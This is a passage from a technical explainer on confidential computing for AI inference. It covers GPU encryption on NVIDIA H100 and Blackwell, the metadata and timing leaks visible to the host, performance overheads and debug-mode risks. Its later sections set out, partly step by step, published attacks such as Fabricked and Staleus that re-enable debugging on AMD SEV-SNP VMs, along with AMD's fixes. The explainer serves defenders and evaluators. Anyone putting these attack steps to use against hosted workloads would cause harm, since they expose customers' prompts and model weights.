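where Pᵢ is the plaintext, Cᵢ is the ciphertext, and E(IV, i) is the AES encryption, under the session key, of the IV combined with the block number. Two identical prompts therefore produce unrelated ciphertexts, and an observer cannot build a dictionary. AES-GCM also attaches a message authentication code, called the authentication tag, to each message.

The IV also prevents replay. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that each end keeps its own count of messages and the receiver uses its own IV, ignoring any value that arrives with the message. If the host resends a recorded message, the receiver is already on the next IV, so the tag doesn't match. The connection therefore has freshness, which designers dropped from large server memories because of the overhead. The overhead is much lower here because messages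 arrive in order, and each end only has to store one number per channel and direction.

An IV must never repeat under the same key. If it did, the host could XOR the two ciphertexts, which would cancel the encryption and leave the XOR of the two plaintexts. NVIDIA's software normally replaces the key before the IVs run out, but its August 2025 release notes list several modes that could not yet replace keys, including the multi-GPU mode on Hopper and the single-GPU modes on Blackwell, the next generation (NVIDIA, 2025). On Hopper, transfers fail when the IVs run out, which is safer than reusing one, but the operator then has to restart the VM to get new keys.

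On the GPU, the firewall blocks the host from most control registers and from the protected region, which can cover about 90% of GPU memory. Once a compute unit has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault, so a badly written GPU program can't accidentally write a prompt to shared memory. Plaintext can leave the region only through an engine that encrypts it.

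### GPU memory stays in plaintext

An H100 does not encrypt its memory while using it and relies on access control alone to keep other software out. NVIDIA's reason is that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits inside the same package as the GPU. It has no removable module where someone could fit an interposer like those used in Battering RAM and DDRop, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the wiring inside to reach the HBM connections. Gu and colleagues consider this highly impractical, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes it.

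A GPU running a model in the ordinary way computes on unencrypted data, and the memory on NVIDIA's large Blackwell GPUs is unencrypted too. Verma and Drean (2026), who tested servers with NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, state in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that both the cores and the HBM work in plaintext. Descriptions of the technology often get this wrong. Hazy Research wrote that all code and data on a confidential H100 are encrypted, and the server maker Supermicro says in *Secure AI* that code and data on its Blackwell systems "remain encrypted during computation".

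NVIDIA's release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, which sit outside the GPU package. NVIDIA makes no such statement there about the B200, whose memory wiring is inside the package. The difference fits the company's reasoning about the H100, because only the exposed wiring gets encryption. NVIDIA says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could refer to either access control or encryption.

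If the firewall ever failed, a hypervisor could read the weights and prompts on an H100 in plaintext, whereas one that got past the access checks on an AMD processor would still face ciphertext. Because the H100's memory is unencrypted, the GPU also has to wipe it and delete its keys before the host reassigns the GPU to another VM. Otherwise, the next customer could read the previous customer's data.

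### What remains visible from the host

NVIDIA has published the source code of some of its drivers, but the GPU's firmware and much of the other software are closed. To find out how the system behaves, Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, added monitoring code to the open drivers and intercepted calls made by the closed parts on an H100 with an AMD SEV-SNP processor. After the 2025 study, they published a revised analysis, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

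The first test covered the firewall around the control registers. A program acting as a hostile host read the whole 16-megabyte register space 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, returned a non-zero value.

This shows that the firewall hides nearly everything, but NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, and the researchers could not tell whether any of the 1,042 exposed values reveals something about a customer's work. They asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them. The host needs some access to manage the GPU, so a small number of exposed registers is not alarming in itself.

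Gu and colleagues found a clearer leak in the messages between the driver and the GPU System Processor, a small controller on the GPU that handles setup and resource management. The driver places its commands in a queue in shared memory. It encrypts each command's contents but leaves the header in plaintext, including a sequence number and the number of queue elements the command occupies. When a command occupies more than one element, the researchers say, an observer can infer its type with high accuracy. Other plaintext fields show which element the reader or writer will use next.

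A host first has to find the queue in many gigabytes of memory, which is easy. The driver keeps a table of the queue's addresses. The table starts at a page boundary, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore check the first value on each 4,096-byte page until it finds one that equals the page's address.

In the 2026 version, the researchers add that a host could reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the position markers, which they say may partly undermine the integrity of execution. The host still cannot write its own commands, because the contents of each command carry an authentication tag.

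Timing also leaks a little information. The team recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor over the lifetime of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was the fixed time needed to send the command, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone watching the shared queue could use this difference to guess how much data is moving. The researchers recommend making every such call take the same time or adding random delays.

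Another gap is in the process for erasing GPU memory. SEC2, the engine that erases it, can decrypt and verify messages but cannot encrypt them. It can therefore reject a forged command to erase memory, but its signal that the erasure has finished is unprotected, and a hostile host could tamper with it.

None of these findings exposes a prompt or a weight, but the researchers had the least visibility into the path that carries them. Weights, prompts and GPU programs go through NVIDIA's CUDA software, part of which is closed source. The researchers could see which keys CUDA requested, and they inferred that CUDA encrypts the data as NVIDIA describes. Gu and colleagues' 2026 paper lists both the confidentiality and the integrity of this path as unknown. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA, but outsiders still depend largely on NVIDIA's own account of how the most valuable traffic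 is protected.

### Links between GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so a server splits them across several, which swap partial results many times for every token. These results are computed from users' prompts, so an attacker who could read or alter them might learn about a conversation or change the answer. The GPUs exchange the results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, usually through switch chips called NVSwitches.

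Early versions of confidential mode on Hopper avoided the problem by allowing only one GPU per confidential VM. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. All eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them go to a single VM, so no other customer shares them. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs stays encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs travels in plaintext. In its announcement of the mode, NVIDIA gives performance as the reason. It adds that attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, which makes sense because the switches handle plaintext.

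The firewall blocks the host's software from accessing any GPU in the group, so this arrangement protects against a hostile hypervisor, but not against someone who can physically intercept the signals between GPUs. Customers can avoid that risk if their model is small enough to run on one H100. If it needs all eight, they have to accept the risk or move to newer hardware.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* attributes the small effect on speed to dedicated hardware that encrypts at close to the link's full rate. Software support came later than the chips. NVIDIA's August 2025 release supported confidential mode on only one B200 per VM, and a user in the same thread later reported that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That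 Won’t Slow You Down* listed encrypted groups of up to eight B200s or B300s. Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected group to a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic, because the GPU's cores still work on plaintext in unencrypted memory. The delays come from communication between the VM and the GPU, where the software has to protect commands as well as data.

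Verma and Drean measured these crossings on a server with eight B300s and Intel TDX processors. They work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference, so they have a commercial interest in the technology. A GPU function is a piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication. The copy rates below are for data going from the processor to the GPU.

| Operation on a B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
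|---|---|---|
| Start a GPU function | 7.4 µs | 26 µs |
| Start a GPU function and wait for it to finish | 14 µs | 55 µs |
| Copy from pinned memory | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Copy from ordinary memory | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

The operating system keeps pinned memory in a fixed place so that a device can read it directly, which normally makes it the fastest way to feed a GPU. In confidential mode the GPU can't read the VM's memory directly, so pinned memory loses this advantage and becomes slower than ordinary memory. Software that uses pinned memory can lose more than 80% of its transfer speed, compared with about a fifth for software that uses ordinary memory. Verma and Drean think this is because NVIDIA has not yet optimised pinned-memory transfers in this mode.

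The delay in starting GPU functions usually matters more for inference. Generating one token can involve starting hundreds or thousands of functions, and each start takes 18.6 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With 500 functions per token, that would add 9.3 milliseconds per token if none of the delay overlapped with useful work. Programs can avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, which record a fixed sequence of functions once and replay it with a single command. When Verma and Drean turned graphs off in vLLM, a widely used inference program, the overhead rose by 25 to 35 percentage points.

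A tiny transfer can also cause a long delay if the program has to wait for it. After each step, the processor reads back the token that the GPU has chosen. Normally it requests the copy and immediately starts preparing the next step. In confidential mode, the request can block the program until the copy finishes, leaving the GPU idle. Engineers have fixed this in two other inference programs, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, by moving the copy to a separate thread so that the main thread can continue.

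Splitting a model across GPUs adds another fixed delay. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange between GPUs took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Since Hopper doesn't encrypt these exchanges, encryption can't be the main cause. The two engineers attribute the delay to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Large transfers slow down less, running at 89% of their normal speed on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper.

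On an ordinary server, an NVSwitch can add up partial results from several GPUs as they pass through. Blackwell's stronger protection also prevents this, because a switch in confidential mode receives only ciphertext, which it can't add. The GPUs have to add the results themselves. Verma and Drean say that Hopper keeps this feature because its design treats the switches as trusted, and that this is one reason multi-GPU work slows down less on Hopper than on Blackwell. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the same multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. Unless later software restored them, the loss of addition in the switch explains less of the difference than they suggest.

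### One request compared with one model load

How much data crosses the boundary depends heavily on what the server is doing. Loading a model with 31 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, onto a single B300 moves 62 gigabytes. At the rates Verma and Drean measured, this takes about 1.1 seconds from pinned memory in normal mode. In confidential mode it takes about 4.1 seconds from ordinary memory, or between 5.6 and 15.5 seconds from pinned memory.

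Suppose a user sends an 8,192-token prompt and receives a 512-token answer. At four bytes per token, the prompt is about 33 kilobytes. Verma and Drean say only a few kilobytes cross the boundary for each generated token, including control data. If "a few kilobytes" means 4,000 bytes, the answer accounts for about 2 megabytes, and the whole request moves about 2.1 megabytes. Loading the model moves roughly 30,000 times as much data.

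Moving 2.1 megabytes at 15 gigabytes per second takes 0.14 milliseconds. The slowdown users experience is far larger. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B with these prompt and answer lengths, handling eight requests at a time on one B300. Throughput fell from 272.4 to 242.4 tokens per second. The eight answers total 4,096 tokens, so generating them would take 16.9 seconds instead of 15.0. Moving the data for all eight requests accounts for about one millisecond of the extra 1.9 seconds.

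Nearly all of the slowdown therefore comes from the number of crossings and the waiting they cause. Faster encryption alone would do little for a typical chat, but it would help a service that often swaps models or has to start new servers quickly when demand rises.

### Measured slowdowns

Published losses range from less than 1% to about half of normal throughput. The H100 rows below come from Hazy Research, the Gemma and Kimi rows from Verma and Drean, and the Qwen3.5 rows from NVIDIA. Hazy Research used AMD processors, and the others used Intel TDX.

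| GPUs | Model | Workload (tokens in/out) | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3B model | Batches of 4–16 | 28.5% slower |
| H100 | 8B model | Batches of 4–16 | 4.6% slower |
| H100 | Qwen-32B | Inputs of about 8,000 | Under 1% more latency |
| One B300 | Gemma 4 31B, unmodified vLLM | 8 requests, 128/128 | 22.0% less throughput |
| One B300 | Gemma 4 31B, unmodified vLLM | 8 requests, 8,192/512 | 11.0% less throughput |
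| Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, unmodified vLLM | 1 request, short prompt | 48% less throughput |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, unmodified vLLM | 32 requests, long prompts | 30% less throughput |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned SGLang | 4–256 requests, 1,024/1,024 | 2.0–7.5% less throughput |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned SGLang | 4–256 requests, 8,192/1,024 | 1.0–3.6% less throughput |

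Larger models generally lose less speed on a given number of GPUs, because each crossing starts more arithmetic. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern on a single H200, a later Hopper GPU, where an 8B model lost 8% of its throughput and a 70B model lost 1%. Longer prompts help for the same reason. Hazy Research measured its loss of under 1% with a fairly large model and long inputs on one GPU, which is close to the best case, so a company serving a 3B model on the same hardware would likely lose more.

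Software explains much of the gap between the Blackwell results. NVIDIA tested a version of SGLang that its engineers had adapted for confidential mode. Verma and Drean mostly tested unmodified vLLM, but they too saw overhead as low as 1% with TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA had also adapted. A customer may therefore see the higher overhead at first, but careful engineering can reduce it to the lower figures.

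NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal mode, but across the 14 combinations of load and prompt length in its table, the average loss of throughput is 3.9%, and the worst is 7.5%. That is still a small loss for most services. Verma and Drean's results are a useful check on NVIDIA's because they are much less favorable, even though their own company sells the technology. However, most of their inference results come from a single run per setting.

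Published tests differ on how batch size affects the overhead. In Verma and Drean's tests, the overhead shrank as the server handled more requests at once. Hazy Research found that it grew for batches of 32 or more. In NVIDIA's tests with 1,024-token prompts, the loss grew from 2.0% with four requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256. One possible explanation is that most of the overhead in unmodified software is a fixed delay per step, which a larger batch spreads over more tokens. Once engineers have removed most of that delay, the remaining overhead may grow with the number of requests. No published test isolates the cause, so an operator has to measure the overhead at the load it expects.

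Some common optimisations work less well in confidential mode. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. This normally saves time, but it adds exchanges between the processor and the GPU. On a single Blackwell GPU, it raised the overhead from 21–26% to about 70%. Spreading a model over more GPUs can also increase the overhead. With a single request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal throughput on four B300s but only 46% on eight. Verma and Drean therefore recommend running two copies of a model on four GPUs each, rather than one copy on eight, when fast responses matter.

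Users may also notice a delay before their first message. Hazy Research measured 2 to 6 seconds for attestation, the check of the processor and GPU, at the start of each chat. NVIDIA describes attestation as a one-time step when the workload starts, which adds no delay to later requests.

The bounce buffer may eventually become unnecessary. Blackwell GPUs support TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential VM check a device and then give it access to the VM's private memory. Hardware at each end of the PCIe connection then encrypts the traffic, so software no longer has to encrypt each message and copy it through shared memory. The processor, the GPU, the GPU's firmware and driver, and any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must all support this. In June 2026, Verma and Drean described Linux kernel support as still to come.

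Direct access would also reduce the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something, which may be how the command queue ended up with plaintext headers. But the VM has to trust the GPU more. With a bounce buffer, a compromised GPU can misuse whatever the VM sends it, but it cannot read the rest of the VM's memory. Under Intel's version of the new scheme, the GPU becomes part of the VM's trusted computing base and can read and write private memory directly.

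## Why debugging must be disabled, and how it has been switched back on

The main TEE products all have a debug mode that turns off some of the protections described so far. Developers need it because a program that runs well on an ordinary server may crash inside a TEE, and the protections against a hostile host also stop engineers from inspecting the program to find the fault.

Memory encryption gives little protection when debugging is enabled, because the secure processor, which holds the key, decrypts memory on request. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) describes the two commands AMD provides for this. For each, the hypervisor gives the secure processor the addresses of a page in the VM and a buffer in the hypervisor's own memory. One command decrypts the page into the buffer. The other encrypts the buffer's contents and writes them into the VM, so the host can change the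 program as well as read its data.

### What debugging tools reveal

Engineers use breakpoints to pause a program just before a suspected fault, but a hostile host can use them to choose when to inspect it. An encryption key may be in the registers for only a few microseconds, too briefly for someone copying memory at random times to catch it, but the host can set a breakpoint that stops the program while the key is there. Without debug mode, a host can still do part of this by interrupting the VM after every instruction, but the saved registers stay encrypted.

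A trace records which instructions a program executed, or which way it went at each branch. Engineers use traces to reconstruct how a program reached a fault. A trace that contains none of the program's data may still reveal some of it, because software that handles text often branches on the characters it reads. Someone with a copy of the code that splits prompts into tokens could compare it with the trace and perhaps work out much of the prompt.

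A memory dump lets an engineer inspect everything a program had in memory when it crashed. A host operator who wants the weights can take one at any time after the model has loaded. On an H100, a full dump of GPU memory would contain the whole model or that GPU's share of it.

Performance counters count events such as completed instructions and cache misses, and engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. A host can use them to follow a computation's progress and learn roughly how long the prompt was, when each token appeared, and perhaps which parts of the model were busy.

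Enough measurements can expose the contents too. In the PowerHooK attack, as AMD describes it, an attacker makes a processor repeat parts of a victim's code and measures its power use until they can extract bytes of an AES key. AMD considers this another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and notes that on SEV-SNP it depends on RAPL, the processor's interface for power readings. A customer can set the VM's policy to require the host to turn RAPL off.

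### Who controls debug mode

The host normally starts a TEE, so on most products it can also start the TEE in debug mode. Manufacturers allow this, but they prevent the setting from being changed while the TEE runs and show it to the verifier, who can refuse to send any secrets if debugging is on.

| Product | Who sets debug mode | When the setting becomes permanent | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
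| Intel SGX | Host software that creates the TEE | At creation | A debug bit in the report |
| Intel TDX | Hypervisor | When the TDX module initialises the VM | A debug bit in the report |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, which should follow the customer's choice | At launch | A debug bit in the VM's policy, which the report includes |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The customer's ordinary VM, which starts the enclave | At launch | Measurements that consist entirely of zeros |
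| NVIDIA GPUs | Host administrator | At reset, until the next reset | A debug status in the GPU's attestation result |

SGX has instructions that let a debugger outside the TEE read and write the TEE's memory, but the processor refuses them if the debug bit is off. A production SGX program appears to an outside debugger as one long instruction, so the debugger cannot pause it partway through. The processor also uses the debug bit to derive the keys that a program uses to encrypt its stored files, so a debug copy cannot decrypt files that the production copy saved.

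Under TDX, the hypervisor must request access to a VM's memory and registers from the TDX module, which grants it only if the VM's debug attribute is on. A separate attribute controls whether software inside the VM may use the processor's performance counters.

On SEV-SNP, the debug bit is part of the guest policy, which also covers options such as multithreading. Giersfeld and colleagues describe these options as the VM owner's choice, but the hypervisor submits them. If it submits a policy that allows debugging, the report shows this and the customer can withdraw.

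Nitro's debug mode is milder. It lets the customer's ordinary VM read the enclave's console, where programs print messages and errors. This can still expose secrets if the software prints them. Amazon replaces a debug enclave's measurements with zeros, so a verifier that requires particular values rejects it without checking a separate debug bit.

NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer-tools mode alongside normal and confidential modes. Software follows the same steps in this mode as in confidential mode, including encrypted transfers, but can use the performance counters and other tools that confidential mode disables. Changing modes requires a reset, which erases the GPU's memory, so the host can't load a model in confidential mode and then switch to developer-tools mode to inspect it. A service that uses a confidential VM and a GPU has a debug setting for each, and a verifier has to check both.

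### A key policy that accepts debug mode

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the verifier's rule for releasing decryption keys can mistakenly also accept a TEE in debug mode. This can happen without anyone making an obviously bad decision.

Suppose a team tests an inference server in debug mode. The tests need a decryption key, so somebody writes a rule that releases the key to any genuine TEE with the right measurement. The team then turns debug mode off and opens the service with the same rule. A dishonest administrator can now start another copy of the server with debug mode on. The program and hardware are genuine, and the signature is valid. On SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP the measurement also matches, because it covers the loaded code but not the debug setting, which is a separate field in the report. The key server sends the key, and the administrator reads it out of memory.

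The same mistake takes a different form on Nitro. A developer whose test enclave can't obtain a key may add the all-zero measurement to the list of accepted values. Every debug enclave has that measurement, so the rule then accepts any program running in debug mode.

Checking the debug setting explicitly closes this gap. It is also sensible to give test systems their own keys that decrypt only dummy weights, so that a forgotten test rule exposes nothing valuable.

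### Why AMD's secure processor can be misled

Even a perfect key policy works only if debugging stays off after the check. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed four attacks that turn debugging on in a production VM on AMD processors: Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior. Unlike DDRop, which did something similar to Intel TDX, these attacks don't need a circuit board on the memory connection.

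AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips connected by the Infinity Fabric. The fabric carries each read or write to its destination, which may be ordinary memory or a device such as a graphics card. XCA, the ETH Zurich project behind the attacks, traces them to a change in who is trusted. The owner of a conventional server trusts the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, so both can reasonably configure the fabric. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but they kept the ability to change parts of that configuration.

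The secure processor uses the same fabric and keeps running as if its reads and writes had reached the right place. An attacker therefore doesn't need the processor's keys, and only has to redirect its traffic or, in Staleus, prevent it from getting the latest copy of the data.

Attacks that switch debugging back on usually target the guest context page, a 4-kilobyte record that the secure processor keeps for each VM. It contains the VM's measurement and its policy, including the debug bit. The secure processor encrypts this page with its own key, but Schlüter, Wech and Shinde note in *FABRICKED* that it doesn't check whether someone has altered the ciphertext. Only the Reverse Map Table, AMD's record of who owns each page, stops the hypervisor from overwriting the guest context page.

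### Fabricked turns debugging on after the check

Fabricked attacks the Reverse Map Table while the secure processor is setting it up. When a server starts, the secure processor sets the routes to ordinary memory and locks them. The BIOS then sets the routes to devices and is supposed to have the secure processor lock those too. Schlüter and colleagues changed the BIOS to skip that step. The secure processor's firmware did not check that the device routes were locked, so they could still be changed.

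When the hypervisor later enabled SEV-SNP, it briefly added a device route covering the addresses where the table is stored. No device responded at those addresses, so the secure processor's writes were lost. The main cores' requests for ordinary memory ignore device routes, but the secure processor's requests follow them first. The researchers could not tell whether this is a hardware bug or an intended feature. The hypervisor then restored the original route. The setup had finished without an error, but the table still held the entries the hypervisor had put there beforehand, including some that let it edit the table.

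From then on, the attacker can wait for a customer. The customer's VM starts with debugging off, and the attestation report correctly shows this. After the customer checks the report and sends a prompt or a decryption key, the hypervisor edits the table so that it can write to the VM's context page. It then replaces the 16-byte block of ciphertext that contains the debug bit.

As with DDRop, the new ciphertext decrypts to noise that sets the debug bit half the time. The hypervisor asks the secure processor to decrypt some of the VM's memory, and if the secure processor refuses, it tries another value. The expected number of tries is

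1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2

In 1,006 experiments, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average and never more than 21. The mean time was 1.59 milliseconds. The VM cannot detect the failed attempts or the successful one.

The attestation report was genuine and accurate when the secure processor signed it. It became false a moment later because the debug setting it describes changed, although the hardware was supposed to keep that setting fixed. Asking for reports more often would probably not help, because the VM has to send each request through the hypervisor, which could restore the original ciphertext before forwarding the request and then turn debugging back on.

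If debugging were enabled on an inference server, the host could read every prompt in the VM's memory. It could also read the session keys that protect traffic between the VM and the GPU, and use them to decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. If the model had already loaded, the host could use its write access to make software in the VM copy the weights back from the GPU.

The same access to the context page lets an attacker forge a measurement. Schlüter and colleagues started a legitimate VM, saved its 48-byte measurement, and copied it into the context page of an altered VM. Every time they tried this, the altered VM received reports that described the legitimate one.

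### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

BreakFAST makes the secure processor use its privileges for the attacker. Some components inside the chip respond to reads and writes at addresses that the hypervisor can change. The attacker gives one of these components the same address as memory belonging to a VM it controls, then asks the secure processor to perform a routine operation on that memory, such as moving a page. The secure processor's write goes to the component's settings, which the hypervisor isn't allowed to change itself.

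Giersfeld and colleagues used a series of such writes to turn off SEV-SNP's checks in the IOMMU, the unit that controls which parts of memory a device can access. A device under the host's control could then reach the victim's memory, and the researchers used this access to enable debugging and forge attestation. The attacks took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, and XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for both.

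Staleus leaves the routes alone and gives the secure processor out-of-date data. Processor cores write new data to their caches first and copy it to memory later. Normally the hardware checks those caches whenever another component uses memory, so that every component gets the same contents. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, found a setting, open to the hypervisor at any time, that makes the secure processor skip this check. They used it to enable debugging as follows:

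1. The attacker starts a VM with debugging allowed, copies its encrypted context page and shuts it down.
2. The customer's VM starts normally, with debugging off. The attacker gives it the same internal identification number as the earlier VM, and it passes attestation.
3. The attacker writes the saved copy to the address where the earlier context page was stored. The copy stays in the cache.
4. The attacker asks the secure processor to create a context page at that address. It prepares the page in memory without checking the cache.
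5. The cache then writes the saved copy over the new page.

The secure processor now has a valid-looking record under the customer's number that allows debugging. The old ciphertext still works because the encryption depends only on the address and the key for context pages, which stays the same until the server restarts. This replay attack exploits the same weakness that interposers exploit at the memory modules, but it requires only software.

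Schlüter and Shinde also used Staleus to discard what a VM had just written to memory. In one demonstration, they discarded random numbers that Linux had supplied to a program, leaving the program with whatever had been in that memory before. If the program used that old data to make encryption keys, an attacker might be able to guess the keys.

Mior also attacks the setup of the Reverse Map Table. It redirects the secure processor's reads and writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the researchers chose a graphics card because they believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them. Dropped writes, as in Fabricked, would fail this check, but the card can store the values and return them. Because the writes go to the card, part of the real table stays uninitialised.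 The researchers then enabled debugging and read and wrote the VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The attack also worked in their tests with ciphertext hiding turned on, because debugging lets the attacker request plaintext.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
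| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 |

Zen 5 is the newest of these AMD processor generations. The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable to Mior, but had no machine of either generation whose BIOS they could change.

The need to change the BIOS may stop an outside hacker who has broken into the hypervisor. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP doesn't rely on this protection and that cloud companies often use their own custom motherboards. The signature check is therefore a weak defense against the cloud company itself. The need for a graphics card is hardly an obstacle on an AI server, which probably has suitable devices already. BreakFAST and Staleus require only control of the hypervisor, so they are more worrying for a customer who trusts the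 cloud company but fears that someone might hack it.

Nobody has shown an equivalent attack on Intel TDX, which has no separate secure processor of this kind. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) gives this as the reason Staleus does not apply to TDX. Intel also relies on checking how untrusted firmware has configured the machine, but its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, and Schlüter and colleagues abandoned their attempt to analyse it. Google's security team reviewed TDX and found no weakness of this type, but also complained about missing documentation. AMD's record probably looks worse partly because AMD has published more of its code.

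### AMD's fixes and what customers can check

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes Fabricked to the missing lock check. Its description of the flaw mentions only some Zen 5 products, but the fixes go back to the EPYC 7003 series (Zen 3). AMD released the main server fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the advisory in April 2026.

The same releases also fix BreakFAST on the EPYC 9004 and 9005 series, according to the firmware versions listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-61972* (2026), a copy of AMD's vulnerability record. AMD has also recommended new platform firmware for Staleus. For Mior, it lists secure-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026, and it planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December. The Hacker News reports that the researchers regard Mior as separate from both Fabricked and its fix.

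AMD's severity scores are a poor guide to the consequences. AMD (2026) rates BreakFAST at 8.5 on the standard ten-point scale, while its advisories rate Fabricked at 5.9 and Staleus at 4.0. The two lower scores reflect damage to integrity but none to confidentiality, although researchers used both attacks to read a protected VM's memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that exploiting Staleus in practice requires precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that their debug attack is deterministic and always works. Their account is more convincing because the attacker's hypervisor controls the order of the steps.

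Customers can't install these fixes themselves because the host controls the firmware, and a hostile host might not install them. But the attestation report includes the version of the secure processor's firmware, and AMD publishes the lowest version that contains the Fabricked fix. That version is 5 on the EPYC 9005 series, 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 29, with an additional flag, on the 7003 series. A verifier that enforces these minimums can reject an unpatched server that would pass a check of only the measurement and the debug bit.

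Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though the provider is the attacker that confidential computing is meant to exclude. Cloud providers were best placed to exploit Fabricked, and they could have known about it for several months before their customers did.

Patching one route at a time may not be enough. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed another flaw that let a privileged attacker write to the Reverse Map Table during its setup. XCA argues that the fabric's settings span dozens of components and are too complex to test exhaustively. It calls for a redesign of the interconnect. Giersfeld and colleagues likewise describe fixes for individual flaws as a stopgap. They criticize the secure processor's use of its highest privileges for operations that don't require them.

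### Running a service without debugging tools

Turning debugging off also takes tools away from the people who run the service. On an ordinary server, an engineer whose inference program keeps crashing can open a crash dump, log in through a remote shell, or attach a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. Any of these could expose real prompts held in the server's memory.

The hardware setting blocks only tools that work from outside the TEE. A remote shell runs as ordinary software inside the VM, so an administrator could use one to read every prompt while the debug bit stayed off. A crash handler that saves memory to an unprotected disk could expose the prompts too. Operators have to leave such programs out of the VM, and a verifier can confirm that they did only by knowing what software the measurement represents.

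Logs can replace some of what operators lose when debugging is disabled, if the program can send out only fields that its developers defined in advance, such as the time, an error code and the number of tokens. Free text is risky because error messages often quote the input that caused them. A message such as "could not read" followed by a patient's medical note would put the note in a file that the host can open. A short error code can't leak a sentence by accident, but a malicious program could encode a prompt as numbers, so someone still has to review the code that fills in the fields.

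The program can replace a full crash dump with a list of the functions that were active when it failed, leaving out the values they were handling. Engineers then try to reproduce the crash on a separate test machine that has debugging on and uses invented prompts and dummy weights. This works well for faults that occur with any input but badly for a fault that only one unusual prompt triggers, because the engineers may never see that prompt unless the user chooses to send it.

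Profiling also moves to test machines. A profile taken in normal mode would miss the delays that confidential mode adds between the VM and the GPU. NVIDIA's developer-tools mode keeps the steps that cause those delays while letting the performance counters run. In production, the program can time its own work and report averages over many requests, which reveal less about any one user than individual timings would.

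Security monitoring is harder to replace. Cloud operators can check an ordinary VM for signs of a break-in from the hypervisor, which runs outside the VM. If someone breaks into a confidential VM through a bug in the inference program, the hardware hides the intruder from the host as well. Only software inside the VM can then detect suspicious activity there, and the intruder may be able to switch that software off.

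## How attestation proves which code is running

A remote user can't inspect a server directly, so they depend on an attestation report to learn whether the processor encrypts memory, whether debugging is off and which inference program is running. Because the report reaches them through a host they distrust, it is useful only if the host can't forge a report, alter a genuine one or reuse an old one.

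Attestation relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with that key and hasn't been changed since. If a processor holds a private key that the host can't read, the host can deliver or withhold the processor's signed reports, but it can't change them without detection.

### A signing key and its certificates

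The proof starts from the chip's root of trust, the secret key and fixed logic from which its other security claims derive. NVIDIA burns a signing key into each GPU during manufacture and says that software, firmware and the host never have access to it. Intel and AMD processors derive their signing keys from secrets in the chip and from the version of their security firmware. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that these keys change with every update to that firmware. A processor with older firmware therefore can't sign as though it had a newer version.

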